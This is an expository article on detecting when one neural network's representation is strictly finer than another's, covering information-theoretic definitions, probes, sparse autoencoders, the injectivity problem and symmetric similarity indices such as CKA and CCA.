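# Asymmetric measures of representational similarity: detecting when one model's concepts are finer than another's

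## Representations, concepts and the question of direction

Research on representational similarity examines how alike two neural networks are internally. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer until it produces an output. The numbers are called activations, and the list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers compare representations to learn, for example, how extra width or depth changes a network, or how closely a network resembles a brain.

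Suppose two networks, A and B, receive the same photographs of pets. Network B only separates dogs from cats. Network A also separates beagles from poodles and Siamese cats from Persians. A therefore draws every distinction that B draws, but B does not draw all of A's. The problem is to find a measure, computed from the activations, that detects this asymmetry.

Most popular similarity scores cannot show which of two networks has the finer concepts, because they are symmetric, meaning that the score is the same whichever network comes first. A score of 0.7 between networks A and B shows that they differ somewhat, but A may have the finer concepts, B may have them, or each may draw some distinction that the other lacks. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about three of the best-known scores, centred kernel alignment, representational similarity analysis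 and mutual nearest neighbours, which measure the degree of alignment but not its direction. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) recommend symmetric scores to anyone who only wants to measure alignment, but concede that such scores can hide which of two systems contains more information.

The direction of the difference matters in practice to an overseer, meaning the person or model that judges another model's behaviour or reads its internal states. If the overseer's concepts are coarser than the model's, two situations that the model treats differently can look identical to the overseer. This particular problem does not arise when the overseer's concepts are finer. A symmetric similarity score can be 0.8 in either case, so it cannot distinguish between them.

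Psychologists studied directional similarity long before anyone compared networks. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reported that 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. It also reported that people shown two block letters in quick succession more often mistook them for the same letter when the standard included the letter under test (17.1% of trials) than when the letter under test included the standard (12.4%). Tversky studied judgements about pairs of objects, but comparing two whole representations is a different problem.

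### Two matrices from the same inputs

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up. A researcher feeds the same N inputs to both networks and records the activations at one layer of each. The recordings form an N × a matrix A and an N × b matrix B. Row i corresponds to the same input in both matrices, and each column holds the activations of one unit, or neuron, over all the inputs. Many measures also require the researcher to centre each column by subtracting its mean, because a constant offset does not help distinguish one input from another.

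A toy version of the pet networks uses four photographs, one unit in B and two in A. The last two columns show A's activations rotated by 45 degrees.

| Picture | B, unit 1 | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A rotated, unit 1 | A rotated, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Poodle | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Siamese | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Persian | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

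### Why units do not line up

It is hard to compare two models by matching each unit of B to a unit of A. The layers may differ in width, and a layer of 768 units has no one-to-one match with a layer of 4,096. The numbering of units is also arbitrary, so unit 12 in one network has no special relation to unit 12 in the other.

Rotation is the more serious obstacle. Before the rotation, unit 1 of A matches B's unit perfectly. Afterwards, neither unit of A separates dogs from cats. Unit 1, for example, is 0 for both the poodle and the Siamese. Each rotated unit has a correlation of 0.71 with B's unit, which looks like a partial match, but A has lost no information. The sum of the two rotated units is positive for both dogs and negative for both cats, and a later layer can compute that sum with its ordinary weights.

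Whether individual axes are meaningful depends on the part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, distinguishes two cases in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, no operation singles out individual axes, so a concept may lie along any direction. In the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the axes there are meaningful.

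Single neurons can still be useful for comparing models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looks for individual neurons that activate for the same inputs across different models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early studies found little direct matching, but later work identified some neurons with consistent meanings across separately trained models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the learned features many researchers had turned to instead. A good match between two units is therefore evidence of a shared concept, but a missing match is only weak evidence that the concepts differ, since a rotation alone would produce it.

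### Concepts and the features that carry them

A concept is a distinction that a network makes between inputs, such as dog versus cat. A feature is a direction or unit in the representation that researchers take to carry one concept. Separating the two terms is useful because, as the rotated table shows, rotating A changes its features but not its concepts. The feature for dog versus cat moves from unit 1 to a diagonal direction.

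The literature uses "feature" more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature only if changing it changes the model's behaviour. This causal condition matters for explaining what a model does, but it is stricter than a comparison of distinctions needs, because a distinction can be present in the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

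Barez and colleagues also say that a concept need not have a human name. A network may draw a reusable distinction that no language has a word for. Comparing two networks on a list of labelled concepts may therefore fail to show which is finer, because the concepts that make a more capable network finer could be the ones missing from the list.

### Reading a representation with a linear probe

The standard tool for studying concepts that have labels is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations h at one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b), a probability for each label. The researcher trains only W and b and keeps the network frozen. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system.

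One experiment trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the ImageNet category of a picture. The probe on raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell to 94% after the first residual block, 77% halfway through the network, and 31% after the sixteenth and last block. This decline was almost perfectly steady, although training doesn't directly reward the middle layers for it.

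In the pet example, a probe that classifies the dog pictures as beagle or poodle would always be correct on A and no better than chance on B. This result is directional, but it covers only the one distinction that had labels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes this limit when it compares probes with a clustering method that needs no labels. The clustering identifies a layer at which a network's broad classes are most distinct, before the representation splits into finer groups.

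Both high and low probe scores can mislead. A high score may partly reflect the probe itself or the chance geometry of the representation. In a small digit classifier, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues recommend training the probe on random labels as a control and subtracting that score from the real one. They also warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, since the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. This second warning matters more here, because showing that A is strictly finer than B requires showing that something in A is missing from B, and a failed probe is the obvious evidence for that.

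Probes are now used for oversight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they went from a diagnostic tool to an active safety monitor, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes their appeal to low compute requirements, since they reuse activations that the model already computes.

### R² on held-out inputs

One can drop the labels and ask a linear map to predict the other network's activations instead. The researcher fits a matrix W on some of the inputs so that AW comes as close as possible to B, and then scores the fit on inputs that played no part in the fitting:

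R²(A→B) = 1 − ‖B − AW‖² / ‖B‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries, and the columns of both matrices are centred. R² is the share of B's variance that A explains. It equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a map that does no better than predicting the mean.

If the pet networks are given many photographs of each breed, with the same activations as in the table, then R²(A→B) = 1, because B's only unit is a copy of A's unit 1. In the other direction, B predicts A's unit 1 perfectly but explains none of the variance in unit 2. The two units have equal variance, so R²(B→A) = 0.5. Rotating A changes neither number, because W compensates for the rotation.

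The scores must be measured on held-out inputs, because a linear map from a network with at least as many independent units as inputs can reproduce any target exactly on the inputs used to fit it. If both networks had that many units, both directions would score 1 on those inputs regardless of what the networks had learned.

R² also weights distinctions by their size. If A's breed unit shrinks from ±1 to ±0.1, R²(B→A) rises to 1/1.01, or about 0.99, although B still cannot separate a beagle from a poodle. A reader of that score would probably call the two networks equivalent.

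### Entropy and conditional entropy

Information theory counts distinctions without regard to their size. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of X and p(x) is the probability of each. It measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about X before seeing it. If the four breeds are equally common, A's activations take four equally likely values and H(A) = 2 bits. B's take two, so H(B) = 1 bit.

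Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is zero exactly when Y determines X. A's activations determine B's, so H(B|A) = 0. B's activations show only that the animal is a dog, for example, which leaves an even choice between beagle and poodle, so H(A|B) = 1 bit. These two values show that A is finer than B, which the symmetric scores could not show, and they stay the same when the breed unit shrinks to a tenth of its size. The formal definition of "finer" uses the same idea of one value determining another. The more familiar mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which model is finer. Here H(A) − H(A|B) and H(B) − H(B|A) both equal 1 bit.

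This answer is too exact for real activations, which are long lists of decimals. Two different photographs almost never produce the same list, so B's activations might identify each photograph uniquely through tiny variations that have nothing to do with breed. H(A|B) would then be zero on any finite sample.

Alain and Bengio faced a related problem. Whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked. The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information as any representation in the network. Yet probes predicted the category far more accurately from the deep layers than from the pixels. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks distil representations that are useful for computation, and that information content in the strict sense does not measure this usefulness. Any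 workable measure of direction has to specify whether the information is extracted by a linear map, a small network, or an observer without limits.

### Sparse autoencoders

Labels cover only known concepts, and R² returns a single number with no indication of which concepts lie behind it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to list a representation's features without labels. It is a small network, trained on the activations of a larger one, that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary:

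h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z holds the strength of each for a given input. An encoder computes z from h. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths, and λ sets how strongly training favours having few active entries in z. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the layer has units, because networks seem to represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions.

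In the rotated version of A, for example, the activations have two dimensions, but a dictionary of four directions, one per breed, reconstructs each picture's activations exactly with a single active entry. Each entry is active for only one breed, whereas each unit responds to two, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. A researcher would then name each entry by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly.

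This dictionary has no entry for "dog". If it had room for only two entries, training might have produced one for dogs and one for cats, but the reconstruction would have been worse. Barez and colleagues describe the same effect in real models and call it feature splitting. For example, an entry that responds to the word "bank" in a small SAE can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and the rare and context-specific ones vary most.

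The number of dictionary entries is therefore a poor guide to which network has finer concepts, because a large SAE trained on the coarser network can easily produce a longer, more detailed list than a small SAE trained on the finer one.

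## What it means for one representation to be finer than another

A definition of "finer" should depend only on the two representations, not on how a researcher trained a dictionary. The simplest such definition starts from the inputs that each representation does not distinguish.

Grouping a finite set of inputs so that those with identical activations in A are together gives a partition, meaning that every input belongs to exactly one group. B's activations give a second partition of the same inputs. Li and Chong (2007), in *A Group Theoretic Model for Information*, call one partition finer than another if each group in the first lies inside a group in the second. They were formalising a little-known 1950s note by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wanted to describe information itself and not just its amount.

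### Three equivalent definitions

If every input has some probability of occurring, A is finer than B when any one of these conditions holds:

- Each group of inputs with the same activations in A lies inside a group with the same activations in B.
- There is a function g such that B = g(A) for every input.
- H(B|A) = 0.

Li and Chong show that the three conditions are equivalent. If each of A's groups lies inside one of B's, then each value of A occurs with exactly one value of B, and g maps each value of A to that value of B. Conversely, if B = g(A), two inputs with the same value of A have the same value of B, so each of A's groups lies inside one of B's. The third condition is equivalent to the second because the conditional entropy of B given A is zero exactly when A determines B.

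Suppose a representation F has a separate unit for each of four equally likely breeds, and a representation C has one unit for dogs and one for cats.

| Input | F | C |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Terrier | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tabby | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Siamese | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

F has four groups of one breed each, and C has two groups of two. Adding F's first two entries gives C's first entry, and adding F's last two gives C's second, so C = g(F). No function recovers F from C, because C is (1, 0) for both spaniels and terriers. As with the earlier pet networks, H(F) = 2 bits, H(C) = 1 bit, H(C|F) = 0 and H(F|C) = 1 bit. F is therefore strictly finer than C, meaning that F is finer than C but not vice versa.

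Because g can be any function, recoding a representation doesn't change how fine it is. Let N be a single unit whose value is 1 for spaniels, 2 for terriers, 3 for tabbies and 4 for Siamese cats. N is exactly as fine as F. Li and Chong compare this to translating a message from English into German, which changes the words but not the message.

Groups are less useful when there are infinitely many possible inputs, each with probability zero, so the general definition uses yes-or-no questions instead. B is measurable with respect to A if knowing A settles every such question about B's value, such as whether B's first unit exceeds 0.5. The Doob–Dynkin lemma states that this holds exactly when B = g(A) for some measurable function g. *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts* (2013) uses the function version and requires B = g(A) only "almost surely", which allows exceptions whose total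 probability is zero. The collection of questions that a variable can settle is called its σ-algebra. *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) notes that σ-algebras correspond one-to-one with partitions when the possible inputs are countable, so in that case the general definition agrees with the one based on groups.

### The four possible outcomes

Every representation is finer than itself in this non-strict sense. If A is finer than B and B is finer than E, then A is finer than E, since one can apply the two functions in turn. Mathematicians call a relation with these two properties a preorder. A preorder allows ties between different objects, such as F and N, and it also allows pairs with no order at all. There are four possible outcomes:

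| Outcome | H(B\|A) | H(A\|B) | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0 | 0 | F, N |
| A strictly finer | 0 | above 0 | F, C |
| B strictly finer | above 0 | 0 | C, F |
| Incomparable | above 0 | above 0 | C, D |

D, in the last row, groups spaniels with tabbies and terriers with Siamese cats. C and D each have an entropy of 1 bit, but neither determines the other. Li and Chong use the same construction to show that equal entropy does not mean equal information. A finer representation always has at least as much entropy as a coarser one, but a representation with more entropy need not be finer. For example, a representation that records only the background of each photograph could have 10 bits of entropy and still not separate dogs from cats.

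Both conditional entropies are needed separately, because combining them can hide which representation is finer. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) describes a distance that Shannon defined alongside his ordering, H(A|B) + H(B|A). This distance is zero exactly when A and B are equivalent. For F and C it is 1 bit in either order, so it shows that they differ but not which is finer.

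Most pairs of representations are probably incomparable. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* that two embedders, models that turn texts or molecules into vectors, generally can't be ordered this way. A more capable model can draw thousands of distinctions that a weaker one lacks and still not be finer, because it misses one that the weaker one draws. Joining the activations of two incomparable models into one longer list always produces a representation finer than both. For example, C and D together identify all four breeds, so their joined list is equivalent to F.

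The same relation also orders the tests researchers use to compare models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full set of distances between inputs determines both each input's nearest neighbours and the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But neither the neighbour sets nor the tree determines the other, so two models can agree on one and disagree on the other.

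### Why the exact definition fails for real networks

The definition, applied literally to trained networks, nearly always classifies two representations as equivalent. Two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so each group contains one input and the two partitions are identical.

Suppose C comes from a real network, and its activations for each photograph are the dog-or-cat code plus offsets of about 0.001 that vary between photographs. F has similar offsets. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, both have an entropy of log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A function can now recover the breed from C, but it is a lookup table with 1,000 rows, keyed to the offsets.

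In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, produce different last-token activations for any two different prompts, with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof treats the squared distance between the two sets of activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore misses the zero set with probability one. Training does not lead into it either, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with none.

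Consistent with this, they found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations of GPT-2 Small.

For any two such models, A and B, someone with A's activations could in principle recover the prompt, run B on it and read off B's activations. So B is a function of A, and by the same argument A is a function of B. Under the exact definition, a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories is as fine as Llama-3.1-70B, and an untrained transformer is as fine as either. Comparing outputs instead of activations doesn't help, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem to a model's output probabilities.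 There are exceptions, such as two words with exactly the same embedding vector, which would collide. Rounding or non-smooth activation functions can create collisions too.

Researchers who used probes ran into the problem earlier. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) assumed that two different sentences almost never share an embedding, which implies that an embedding contains as much information about grammar, or anything else, as the sentence itself. *Pareto Probing* (2020) quotes the conclusion that "we know the answer *a priori*" when we search embeddings for syntax.

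There are three main ways to repair the definition, and each changes what "finer" means.

### Limiting the observer

A lookup table keyed to meaningless decimals is a function, but it does not work on new photographs. One can rule it out by choosing a predictive family, the set of functions an observer may use, and calling A finer than B only if some function in the family computes B from A. "Finer" then means that this observer can read B's distinctions from A, not merely that A determines them.

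The answer now depends on the family of maps. With linear maps, F is strictly finer than N, although the two were equivalent before. Multiplying F's four entries by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and summing them gives N, but no linear map turns N's single number back into F's four-entry code. N is no longer finer than C, because a straight line from N explains only 80% of the variance in the dog-or-cat code. C cannot determine N either, so the two are now incomparable.

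Allowing a larger family of maps can make two representations look more alike, but never less. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove this and check it on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. For every pair, affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) gave the highest similarity, followed by rotations with rescaling and then rotations alone. A representation that is strictly finer than another for a linear observer may therefore be equivalent to it for an observer that uses a small neural network.

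For some families of maps, the "finer than" relation is also not transitive, so it is not an ordering. A network with ten hidden units might compute B from A, and another might compute E from B, even though no network of that size can compute E from A. Linear maps avoid this problem because composing two of them gives another linear map.

*Pareto Probing* describes how researchers responded to the injectivity problem by limiting the complexity of their probes, which produced larger differences between representations. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the observer's training data instead. For an observer who learns from few examples, processing a representation can increase the information available, which is impossible in ordinary information theory. B could therefore be more informative than A to that observer, even though it is computed from A.

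### Adding noise or a tolerance

Another repair is to add noise to the activations before comparing them. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) adds Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. Activations much closer together than the noise become indistinguishable, so the information a layer carries about its input falls to roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart. In the sample of 1,000 photographs, noise of about 0.05 would hide the offsets of 0.001 but not the gap between dogs and cats. C would again carry about 1 bit and F about 2.

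"Finer" now applies only to distinctions above a chosen size, and the size chosen can determine the result. Goldfeld and colleagues also rounded activations into bins, using a dataset of 4,096 inputs. With small enough bins, the measured information approached 12 bits, the entropy of the dataset, regardless of what the network had learned.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the noise level has to be adapted to each layer when activations have no fixed range. The same problem arises when comparing two models, because multiplying C's activations by 1,000 adds no distinctions but makes its meaningless offsets much larger than the noise. One sensible way to choose the level is by how much noise a network can tolerate. Goldfeld and colleagues trained digit classifiers with different levels of internal noise. The classifiers averaged 50 validation errors both with no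 noise and with a standard deviation of 0.05, so noise of 0.05 hides only differences that these classifiers can do without. The average rose to 86 errors at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, use a tolerance and search for near-collisions. Starting from random pixels, they adjust an image until one network's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. They then check whether a second network also represents the two images alike, as it should if the first network is finer. A second network with constant output passes this test whatever the first network is, which makes it the coarsest possible representation.

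Two image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation scored 0.97 out of 1 on centred kernel alignment, a standard symmetric index, but only 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other on the search-based score. Nanda and colleagues also compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images. The score was 0.51 when the search used the resistant network and 0.41 when it used the ordinary one. Neither score is close to 1, so the two networks look incomparable despite the asymmetry. The results depend heavily on the type of search, and every score was below 0.1 when the images were also chosen to make the second network's representations of them as different as possible.

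Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, say that A approximately determines B if H(B|A) ≤ ε for some small ε. This tolerance allows for cases where A falls slightly short of determining B, but it doesn't solve the injectivity problem, where H(B|A) is already zero. The errors can also add up, since H(B|A) ≤ ε and H(E|B) ≤ ε only guarantee that H(E|A) ≤ 2ε. Darrin and colleagues instead use deficiency, the smallest error left when simulating B from A.

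### Comparing named concepts

One can also compare two representations on a single concept. F and C are equivalent on species, since both separate dogs from cats, but F is strictly finer on breed. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about a detailed task, they also contain the same information about any coarser version of it. They tested a related prediction on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. They measured how well one network's activations could replace another's, and the score for the 20 broad classes was almost always at least as high as the score for the 100 detailed ones.

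Naming the concepts is not enough to remove the injectivity problem. If the activations determine the whole input, they also determine its species and breed. A researcher still has to specify how to read a concept's value from the activations, usually by choosing a limited observer or a threshold.

Wentworth and Lorell avoid this step by starting from variables in a probabilistic model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The observations must be independent given either agent's variable. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses.

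She has this guarantee exactly when either observation alone determines her variable. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either observation as his variable. It is sufficient because Bob's variable must determine anything that each observation determines on its own. Temperature is an example, since it can be determined from either of two distant parts of a gas, whose detailed states are otherwise independent.

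If Bob's variable satisfies the same condition, the two variables determine each other, so neither can be strictly finer. But if only Alice's does, one can be strictly finer than the other. Wentworth and Lorell work through a simpler case with the same kind of asymmetry. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then 1,000 times more. The bias explains all the dependence between the two batches, and both batches usually have the same majority, heads or tails. The bias therefore approximately determines the majority. But the majority does not determine the bias, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time would both almost always give a majority of heads.

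When researchers compare named concepts, "finer" applies only to the concepts they compared. F could be finer than C on every listed animal but coarser on the furniture in the background.

### Four things that do not make a representation finer

A representation with more dimensions does not necessarily make finer distinctions. Copying C's two units 500 times gives 1,000 dimensions that still separate only dogs from cats, while N separates four breeds with one dimension. Real embeddings are also highly redundant. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept 2 of the 3,584 dimensions of the text embedder gte-Qwen2. Its average classification score was then 76.34, slightly above the 75.69 that another embedder, E5-large, scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Most of these classification tasks had only two labels,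 such as positive or negative reviews, and performance on finding relevant documents fell faster as dimensions were removed. However, *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites work in which randomly removing up to half of the dimensions did only minor harm even to finding relevant documents.

A network that is more accurate on its training task can have coarser concepts outside that task. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier with nine objectives. Cosine softmax reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.0% for the standard objective. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to recognise car models. Accuracy was 60.3% with the standard network and only 36.7% with the cosine softmax network. On pet breeds the gap was less than one percentage point,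 probably because ImageNet's labels include many dog breeds. The cosine softmax network had kept the distinctions its training rewarded and made others harder for a linear classifier to use.

Tight, well-separated class clusters can be a misleading sign of sharper concepts. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the objectives that separated ImageNet's classes more strongly also produced features that were less useful for other tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) likewise warns that compressing classes into tight clusters may limit the variety of features that a network needs for unfamiliar data.

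A tight cluster can also have distinctions inside it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five arbitrary pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels. Its activations formed five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones. An algorithm that never saw the original labels split each cluster in two, and a linear classifier trained on the result recognised the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, nearly matching a network trained on all ten labels. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model trained on species names, where differences within a species lie in directions perpendicular to the differences between species.

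A larger feature dictionary doesn't make a representation finer either. Four entries are enough to describe F completely, but a six-entry sparse autoencoder trained on C could contain three copies of the dog direction and three of the cat direction. The copies would not raise its training loss, because the penalty depends only on the total strength of the active entries.

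## Symmetric indices: RSA, CCA, CKA and Procrustes

Researchers usually compare two networks with a symmetric index, and rarely test whether one network's concepts are finer than the other's. Computing the index requires only the two activation matrices, not labels or a feature dictionary. The best-known symmetric indices are representational similarity analysis (RSA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and the Procrustes distance. They differ mainly in which transformations of the activations they ignore.

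### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares relations between inputs, so it doesn't require matching units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it for neuroscience in 2008. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a typical use, in which researchers showed the same images to macaques and humans, recording the macaques' neurons with electrodes and scanning the humans' brains. The two kinds of measurement have no units in common, but researchers can use either to find which images produce similar activity.

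Klabunde and colleagues set out the steps:

1. For each network, compute the dissimilarity between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an N × N matrix.
2. Keep one triangle of each matrix, since the other repeats it, and write it as a list of N(N−1)/2 numbers.
3. Correlate the two lists.

The original version of RSA used Pearson correlation to compare activations in the first step and Spearman's rank correlation in the last. Other choices are common, and they affect which transformations leave the score unchanged. With Euclidean distances in the first step, rotations, constant offsets and uniform rescaling don't change the score, but with Pearson correlation in that step, a rotation can.

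Suppose F has a unit for each of four breeds, two of dogs and two of cats, and C separates only dogs from cats. In F, two photographs are at distance 0 if they show the same breed and √2 otherwise. In C, they are at distance 0 if they show the same species and √2 otherwise. The distances differ only for pairs of the same species but different breeds. With many photographs of each breed, these are a quarter of all pairs, and the Pearson correlation between the distances in F and C is 0.577.

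### Canonical correlation and its variants

CCA looks for linear combinations of units that match across the two networks. It first finds weights w and v that make the correlation between Aw and Bv as high as possible, and calls this correlation ρ₁. It then looks for the next-best pair of combinations, which must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller representation has no independent directions left. The usual score is the mean:

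CCA(A, B) = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c) / c, with c = min(a, b)

Here a and b are the numbers of independent directions, which may be smaller than the numbers of units. Applying any invertible linear map leaves this score unchanged, even if the map stretches some directions and shrinks others. In *SVCCA* (2017), Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced CCA as a tool for comparing deep networks. They wanted this invariance because the next layer's weights can undo any such map.

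They also found that many low-variance directions were mostly noise, so their version, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps only enough principal components of each layer to explain 99% of its variance. This step can delete the concepts that make one network finer. In the pet network whose breed unit has shrunk to ±0.1, the species unit alone explains 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the breed unit before comparing the networks.

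Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept every direction but gave the minor ones less weight. They had noticed that many canonical correlations went on changing long after a network's performance had settled, and they interpreted those directions as noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

PWCCA(A, B) = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

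where hᵢ is A's i-th canonical combination, scaled to unit length, and zⱼ is the j-th unit of A. The weights αᵢ sum to 1. A combination gets a large weight if it accounts for much of A's activity.

PWCCA takes its weights from only the first network, so swapping the networks can change the score. Morcos and colleagues note that their distance is "non-symmetric". But this asymmetry does not indicate containment. F's breed directions have no counterpart in C, so the sum omits them. F and C have a single canonical correlation, which equals 1 and receives all the weight, so PWCCA is 1 in both orders.

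The asymmetry can also be large when each network represents a distinction the other lacks. Suppose one network has a species unit with values ±9 and a coat-length unit with values ±1, and another has a species unit with values ±1 and a background unit with values ±9. The canonical correlations are 1 for species and 0 for the rest. PWCCA is 0.9 with the first network's weights and 0.1 with the second's, because species accounts for much more of the first network's activity.

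### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any index invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same result for all representations that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are training examples, so even the full training set would be too small for such an index to distinguish those layers.

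Their alternative, CKA, resembles RSA. For each network it computes the dot product between the centred activations for every pair of inputs, which gives the matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long vectors. For the linear version this simplifies to

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of A and every unit of B. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, offsets and uniform rescaling, but not the stretching of single directions. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, calls CKA one of the most widely used metrics for comparing networks.

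Kornblith and colleagues tested the indices on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random initialisation. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, the CCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%, and linear regression, with the R² values of both directions added together, 45.4%. CKA's lead was much less clear on transformers, where every index did reasonably well. The test measures whether an index can match the same layer across retrained networks, so a high score is little evidence that the index could detect a finer layer.

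A second form of the CKA formula shows what the score weights. Each principal component of A is a pattern uᵢ of values over the inputs, with variance λᵢ. B has patterns vⱼ with variances μⱼ. Then

CKA(A, B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Large components dominate CKA. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, because separately trained networks tend to agree on their large components, but it is a drawback for detecting refinement. The pet network with units for species and breed has a CKA of 0.707 with a network that has only the species unit. Shrinking the breed unit to a tenth of its size, which raised R² to 0.99, raises CKA to 0.99995.

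### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting A to fit B as closely as possible:

d(A, B) = min_Q ‖AQ − B‖ = √(‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖\*)

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the layers differ in width, one can append columns of zeros to the narrower layer's matrix, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes. Researchers often first centre both matrices and scale them to ‖A‖ = ‖B‖ = 1, so that offsets and overall scale have no effect.

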